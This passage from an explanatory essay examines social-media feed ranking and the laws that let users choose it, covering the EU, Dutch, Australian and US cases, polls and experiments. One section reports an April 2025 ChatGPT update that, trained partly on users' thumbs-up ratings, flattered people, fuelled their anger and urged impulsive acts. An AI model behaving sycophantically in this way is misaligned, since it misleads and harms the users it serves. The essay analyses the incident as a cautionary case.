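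Cooper and Arnao's explanation also has a weakness, which they discuss. TikTok broke into the market with a feed that was even better at predicting engagement. They reply that TikTok depends on advertising, as its rivals do, so it had the same incentives. If so, more competitors funded by advertising would not help much, and how a company earns its money may matter more than how many rivals it has.

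### A chatbot that learned to please

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. As with a feed, the company chooses the signals and how much each one counts. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

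OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

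The mistake came about in much the same way. A company picked a measurable sign of approval, a capable system learned to produce more of it, and the company gave a good A/B result more weight than the doubts of people who had looked at the product. The case is also a warning for anyone who wants to rank feeds by ratings instead of clicks, because a thumbs-up is a stated preference, and people sincerely gave it to answers that were bad for them.

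The parallel is weaker on motive. In Stepanov's memo, an executive learns of a harm and protects the metric anyway. OpenAI's account contains nothing similar, but the company wrote it, and nobody has leaked documents to compare it with. OpenAI also reversed the change within days, while Facebook took years to reduce the weight of the angry reaction to zero. This may be partly because a sycophantic answer is easy to recognise when the user can read all of it. Someone whose feed has become angrier sees only ordinary posts by other people and can't tell which calmer ones the ranking left out.

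## Letting users choose how their feed is ranked

Companies have ranked feeds by objectives that failed their users, sometimes without knowing it and sometimes to protect a metric. One remedy is to let users choose the objective. This appeals to people who disagree about what makes a good feed, because no one has to decide for everyone else.

The simplest way to give users a choice is to let them turn off the company's ranking and see, for example, a chronological feed. A law can also change the default, so that the company needs users' consent before it uses data about them to rank their feeds. A more ambitious approach is to let other companies, charities or individuals write ranking algorithms, so that users can choose one much as they choose a web browser.

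### The European duty

Two articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) deal with feed choice. Article 27 covers every online platform except those run by the smallest companies. A platform that uses a recommender system must explain the system's main parameters in plain language in its terms and conditions. If it offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must let users choose among them and change their choice at any time. The control must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the app where the ranked items appear.

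Article 38 applies only to "very large" platforms and search engines, which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, defines as those that 10 percent of the EU's population visits each month. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour.

Because Article 38 guarantees that a large platform has at least two ways to order its feed, Article 27 requires the platform to put a switch beside the feed. But the alternative doesn't have to be chronological or work well. For example, a list of the most popular videos in the country would satisfy Article 38.

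These duties have applied to the first group of very large platforms since late August 2023, and Article 27 has applied to other platforms since 17 February 2024. The European Commission enforces the Act against the largest companies, and national authorities enforce it against the rest. Peers notes that in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to its list of search engines.

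The Commission has also challenged the design of feeds more broadly. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that in July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that features of Instagram and Facebook encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults. The finding isn't final, and Meta can contest it.

### The Dutch case against Meta

A Dutch civil court has closely examined the duty to offer a switch. According to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), the Dutch digital-rights group sued Meta in 2025 over how Facebook and Instagram offered users a choice of feed ranking. It won in Amsterdam on 2 October 2025. Meta appealed, but the appeal court upheld the whole ruling and doubled the penalty for non-compliance.

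The court ordered Meta to let users switch easily between feeds from the feed itself, and to keep their choice when they check their messages or close the app.

Choosing a feed takes much less effort if the app remembers the choice. Suppose a woman opens Instagram 12 times a day and wants the feed of accounts she follows. If the app saves her setting, she switches once. If it reverts every time she closes it, she has to switch about 360 times a month, and each time she forgets, she gets the ranked feed. Each switch might take a single click, as Thaler's condition for a good nudge requires, but opting out would still take a lot of effort. The company would also see in her log that she often used the ranked feed, and could mistake this for a preference.

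Bits of Freedom then spent months checking whether Meta had obeyed the court. Meta introduced the changes in phases, and two months after many users had received them, at least 4 percent still had the old design. Meta also regularly showed users different versions of the same screen, so when testers saw something unexpected, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order. In August 2026, Bits of Freedom concluded that Meta now seems to comply with all of the court's orders. As Meta's opponent in the case, it had little reason to favor the company. Meta has taken the case to the highest Dutch court.

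### Australia's pop-up

An option to change how a feed is ranked is little use to people who don't know it exists. Australia's government tried to address this in a draft bill on 8 September 2026, under the slogan "My Feed, My Way". The bill would require platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to offer the choice in a pop-up message, according to Pearlman (2026) in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. Anyone who opted out would see posts from friends and the people they follow. Pearlman contrasts this with the EU, where analysts say platforms got round the EU's rule by making the option hard to find.

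Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports. To win the Greens' support in the Senate, the government agreed to raise the maximum fine from its proposed 109 million Australian dollars (72 million US dollars) to 5 percent of a company's global revenue. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the Act if his party wins the 2028 election.

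The Act lets users opt out of algorithmic feeds, but those who do nothing stay in. Most of the experts Pearlman consulted would have preferred an opt-in rule, under which feeds aren't algorithmic unless the user asks, though they expected a fierce backlash from the companies. Rashina Hoda, a software engineering professor at Monash University, worried about inertia among people who have spent decades with default settings. The large effect of automatic enrolment in Thaler and Sunstein's pension example supports her concern.

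The American government had already objected to the stronger version. Its September comment on the draft, quoted in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026), warned against "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, defended the plan as a matter of freedom, saying in September, "If people want to doomscroll… that's up to them." In October he told Parliament that Australians could now "decide themselves" what they see, instead of someone in the United States deciding. But under an opt-out rule, a company in the United States still decides what people see if they close the pop-up without reading it.

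A well-designed pop-up could avoid much of this problem. If users had to answer before they could scroll, and both buttons were equally prominent, nobody would end up with a ranked feed just because they never changed the setting. But if the pop-up had a large button for keeping the current feed and a small link for changing it, most people would probably press the button.

Some supporters of user choice also overestimate its benefits. In Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the public health researcher Brooke Nickel argues that more control over feeds can protect people from false health claims. It can for people who follow reliable accounts, but in the 2020 Facebook experiment, users given a chronological feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources.

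### Feeds for American teenagers

In the United States, most of the activity has been at the state level. Moehring and colleagues counted more than 75 bills about social media algorithms in 35 states in 2023 and 2024, and more than a dozen became law. Companies and their trade groups challenged many of these laws in court.

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, signed in September 2024, changes the default for minors. Platforms need a parent's consent before giving a minor a feed that selects or orders posts using information about the minor or their device. Without that consent, they may still show posts from accounts the minor has asked to follow.

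Meta sued over the law on 13 November 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) describes Meta's feeds as the work of employees who write the company's moderation policies and design algorithms "to curate third-party content". This description helps a free-speech argument, because American law protects editorial judgement. Meta often presents its feed as a reflection of what each user wants, but it told the court that its own staff arrange the feed.

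Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia on 26 August 2026, eight days into a trial over harm to children. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the cost at up to $17.1 billion. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

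The settlement's terms on feeds apply to users under 18, who can make a non-personalised feed their default on Instagram and Facebook and turn off autoplay. Meta (2026) adds that it will remind them of the feed option from time to time and that parents can make the setting compulsory. Teenagers will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. The prompts must include clear options for turning off autoplay and the personalised feed, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026). The timing of the prompts makes sense on the two-selves model. Most of the terms last ten years.

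The settlement sets much stronger defaults elsewhere. Teenagers get a two-hour daily limit and a block on the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. The personalised feed, however, stays on until somebody changes it. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, calls the non-algorithmic feed the settlement's "most significant lever for reducing compulsive use" and criticises the states for leaving it as an opt-in setting.

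About $5 billion of the payment depends on what Meta's rivals do. According to Meta, YouTube and TikTok would have to adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. They wouldn't have to offer a choice of feed, so the deal puts little pressure on TikTok, whose feed depends most heavily on personalisation, to offer one.

The table compares what the four arrangements do for a user who never touches a setting.

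| Arrangement | Who can choose | Alternative to the platform's ranking | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | Users of the largest platforms | At least one option without profiling | The platform decides |
| Australia's 2026 Act | Social media users | Posts from friends and followed accounts | Ranked feed |
| California's law on minors | Parents of minors | A feed that doesn't use data about the minor | Alternative feed |
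| Meta's settlement | Users under 18 and their parents | A non-personalised feed | Ranked feed |

### Do people use the choice?

In the 2023 X experiment, 76 percent of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, but they didn't necessarily prefer it, since it was the default. The other 24 percent is a surprisingly large share for a non-default setting. This may be because X displayed the two feeds as neighbouring tabs at the top of the screen. Moehring and colleagues attribute the low use of non-default feeds elsewhere partly to how hard they are to find and understand.

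Polls suggest that more people want a chronological feed than have one. YouGov's 2026 survey *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46 percent of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26 percent prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44 percent prefer algorithmic feeds and 38 percent prefer chronological ones.

The reversal has several possible explanations. People who like what the algorithm shows them may use social media more as a result. Someone who scrolls for three hours a day would also run out of posts from friends, so she has a greater need for a system that finds other posts. Or the ranked feed may have shaped the tastes of those who use it most, as the default health plan shaped Mary's. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations, and many respondents may never have spent a week with each kind of feed.

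The result also depends on whether one counts people or hours. Suppose the heaviest users are 20 percent of the public but account for 60 percent of the time spent. The poll's figures then imply that everyone else prefers chronological feeds by about 48 to 21.5 percent. Chronological order leads by 20 points if each person counts equally, but by only about 7 points (42 to 35) if people are weighted by their time on the apps. A company that judges feeds by total minutes is in effect weighting users by time.

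Teenagers have several ways to adjust their feeds, but the controls are hard to make sense of. Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, published in November 2026, describes a review by Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, of the controls on the five platforms most popular with American teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. He found nine common types, which vary widely from one platform to another. Moy considers them quite limited and points out that people outside the companies know little about how platforms label content or how the controls change a feed. His review doesn't cover how many teenagers use the controls, but a teenager who can't see whether a control works has little reason to keep using it.

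### Can people tell which ranking serves them?

Letting users choose a ranking helps only if they can recognise the better one. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested whether people can, using an online experiment with 284 Americans. He used lotteries instead of posts so that he could calculate how much each item was worth to each person.

Each lottery paid $0, $5 or $10, with different odds. Participants first stated the guaranteed amount they would accept in place of a 50 percent chance of $10, which revealed their taste for risk. They then chose from ranked lists of ten lotteries. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how much someone with the participant's taste for risk would value them. The other imitated a self-interested platform and ranked them by that value minus the lottery's expected cost to the platform. Suppose a participant would be equally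 happy with a safe lottery that costs the platform $4.60 on average and a risky one that costs $6. The platform's algorithm would rank the safe one higher because it costs the platform less.

Participants knew the rankings only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", and used each for ten rounds. They adapted to some extent, taking the top lottery 44.6 percent of the time with the algorithm that served them and 21.3 percent of the time with the platform's. The platform's algorithm still cost them about 57 cents of value per round.

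Participants then received a dollar, which they could keep or spend to improve their chances of getting the algorithm they wanted for ten more rounds. A 50% chance of getting either algorithm was free, and each extra percentage point cost two cents, so a guarantee cost the whole dollar. On average, people paid 14 cents toward the better algorithm. How much they paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it, and even adding the time they saved and the order in which they encountered the algorithms explained almost none of the variation.

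Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers. The experiment gives this some support, but its prices weaken the evidence. Only one of the last ten rounds could pay out, so raising the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50 to 100 percent was worth roughly 29 cents (half of 57) but cost a dollar. A participant who understood this would have paid nothing, however much the better algorithm helped her. We would therefore expect no link between benefit and payment whether participants were well informed or confused. That people paid at all suggests that they sensed a difference but couldn't judge how much it was worth, or that they found one list less tiring to use.

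They also had no description of either algorithm. Schleef suggests testing whether information would help, and it probably would, since "ranks by your tastes" is easier to judge than a colour and a number. But real feeds are harder to judge in another way, because the odds of each lottery were printed on the screen, while a user who picks a feed has to notice what months of it do to her mood, opinions and sleep.

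### A market of rankers

If people can judge rankings reasonably well, competition could produce better ones. Schleef traces this idea to Paul Resnick and Hal Varian, who in 1997 imagined online shops and recommender systems as separate businesses, so that a customer could take her preferred recommender from shop to shop. In 2020, Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed "middleware", software from an independent provider that sits between a platform and its users and ranks what they see.

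Bluesky already lets users choose how their feed is ranked. Anyone can run a custom feed on their own server. When a user opens that feed, the server sends back an ordered list of posts, which Bluesky's app fetches and displays. Users can subscribe to several feeds and switch between them without losing their account, friends or old posts.

It would be harder to do the same on Facebook. Many of its posts are visible only to friends, so an outside ranker would need access to things that people shared with a few hundred others. It would also start without Facebook's years of data on what each user clicks, so its predictions would be worse. The ranker would also need money for servers. If advertising paid for them, it would have the same incentives as Facebook. Charging users a fee would avoid those incentives, and Schleef thinks platforms might profitably sell better recommendations. But people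 who can't or won't pay would be left with the engagement-driven feed.

The law may also be hard to apply to rankers that don't belong to the platform. Under a recent ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, a service that uses an algorithm to control how content spreads can lose its legal protection as a host, which keeps it from being liable for every post. In *The Algorithm, Singular*, Hof (2026) argues that this ruling is hard to apply to open social networks. On Bluesky, for example, the same post can be at the top of one person's custom feed and missing from another's, and no single operator controls how far it travels.

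### Is "ranked or chronological" a false choice?

Most feed-choice laws let users choose between the platform's own ranking and a chronological or non-personalised feed. In a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring and colleagues call this a false choice. A platform could also rank by survey answers, by quality or by what people on opposing sides both approve of. A law that only lets users turn off the platform's ranking does nothing to bring about such feeds.

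They also think an off switch for ranking can backfire. Suppose a company adds a chronological feed because the law requires it, and prolific posters soon fill it with spam. If 90 percent of the users who try it go back, the company can announce that 90 percent of people prefer its ranking, even though those users have only shown that they prefer it to a feed the company had no reason to improve. Chronological order also can't work on services like Netflix, where there are no accounts to follow.

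They also object to rules against personalisation. They argue that the problem with engagement ranking is what it maximises, not its use of personal data. A feed that predicts which videos a user would call worth her time also needs data about her, so a ban on using personal data would rule out some of the best alternatives as well as the feeds it targets.

The group would therefore require platforms to offer an easily accessible choice of rankings, including at least one designed for long-term value to users, and to honour what users say they want to see or block. Minors would get the long-term ranking by default. If a platform didn't know enough about what benefits minors in the long run, it would have to give them a non-personalised feed until it did. Outside the United States, where constitutional protection of companies' speech is less of an obstacle, the group would make the long-term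 ranking the default for adults too.

This argument is convincing about what would be possible, but it understates the case for the chronological feed. The Twitter users who rated their posts wanted to see almost as many from the chronological feed as from the engagement-ranked one. A chronological feed is also easy to check, because anyone can see whether the posts are in time order. "Long-term value" has no such test, and the company would choose how to measure it. Moehring and colleagues propose year-long experiments, published results and independent audits, which might work but would demand far more of a regulator than reading timestamps.

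EPIC proposes a rule in between. By default, platforms could personalise a user's feed only with data that reflect their express preferences, such as the accounts they follow or the topics they ask for. Adults could opt in to a feed that also uses their behaviour. An auditor would have to check which data the system uses, which is harder than checking the order of posts but easier than measuring whether people's lives have improved. The simulation with Twitter users' ratings suggests that such a feed could still be dull or one-sided, but at least those faults would come from what people had asked for.

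The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about all such rules because they leave Meta's advertising business unchanged. A company with that business will offer the alternatives the law requires and still profit when people don't use them.

### Who writes the menu

A menu of feed rankings is also choice architecture, because the platform decides which rankings to offer and which one to use for people who don't choose. Carolyn would face the same decisions if she let her pupils choose how the cafeteria displays its food. Small differences in the menu can influence which ranking people choose more than their preferences do.

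Suppose, as in YouGov's figures, that 46 percent of people prefer a chronological feed, 26 percent prefer a ranked one and 28 percent don't mind. Suppose also that only one in five of those with a preference ever changes a setting. With these same preferences, the share of people who end up with a chronological feed depends on how the choice is presented. It is about 9 percent if the ranked feed is the default and about 95 percent if the chronological feed is. If everyone has to choose before scrolling, and those who don't mind split evenly, it is 60 percent.

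The labels matter as well. "For You" suggests a feed made for the user's benefit, while "non-personalised" implies that something is missing. A company could call the same two feeds "Picked by our algorithm" and "People you follow". Timing also matters, because a new user hasn't tried either feed and someone in the middle of a late-night visit may not be in a state to judge. It would be fairer to let people try each feed for a week and then ask them in the morning.

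A menu of rankings is still better than none. People rarely have to choose between rankings, so they can give the choice more thought than they give to any single post, and a regulator can inspect a settings screen much more easily than a neural network. But a company can keep changing the screen. When Bits of Freedom was testing Meta's new switch, Meta was showing different versions to different groups to find out which worked best. The court had specified what the switch must do, but Meta could still choose the metric for comparing the versions, and a company can use such a metric to make a switch either easier to find or more likely to be ignored.
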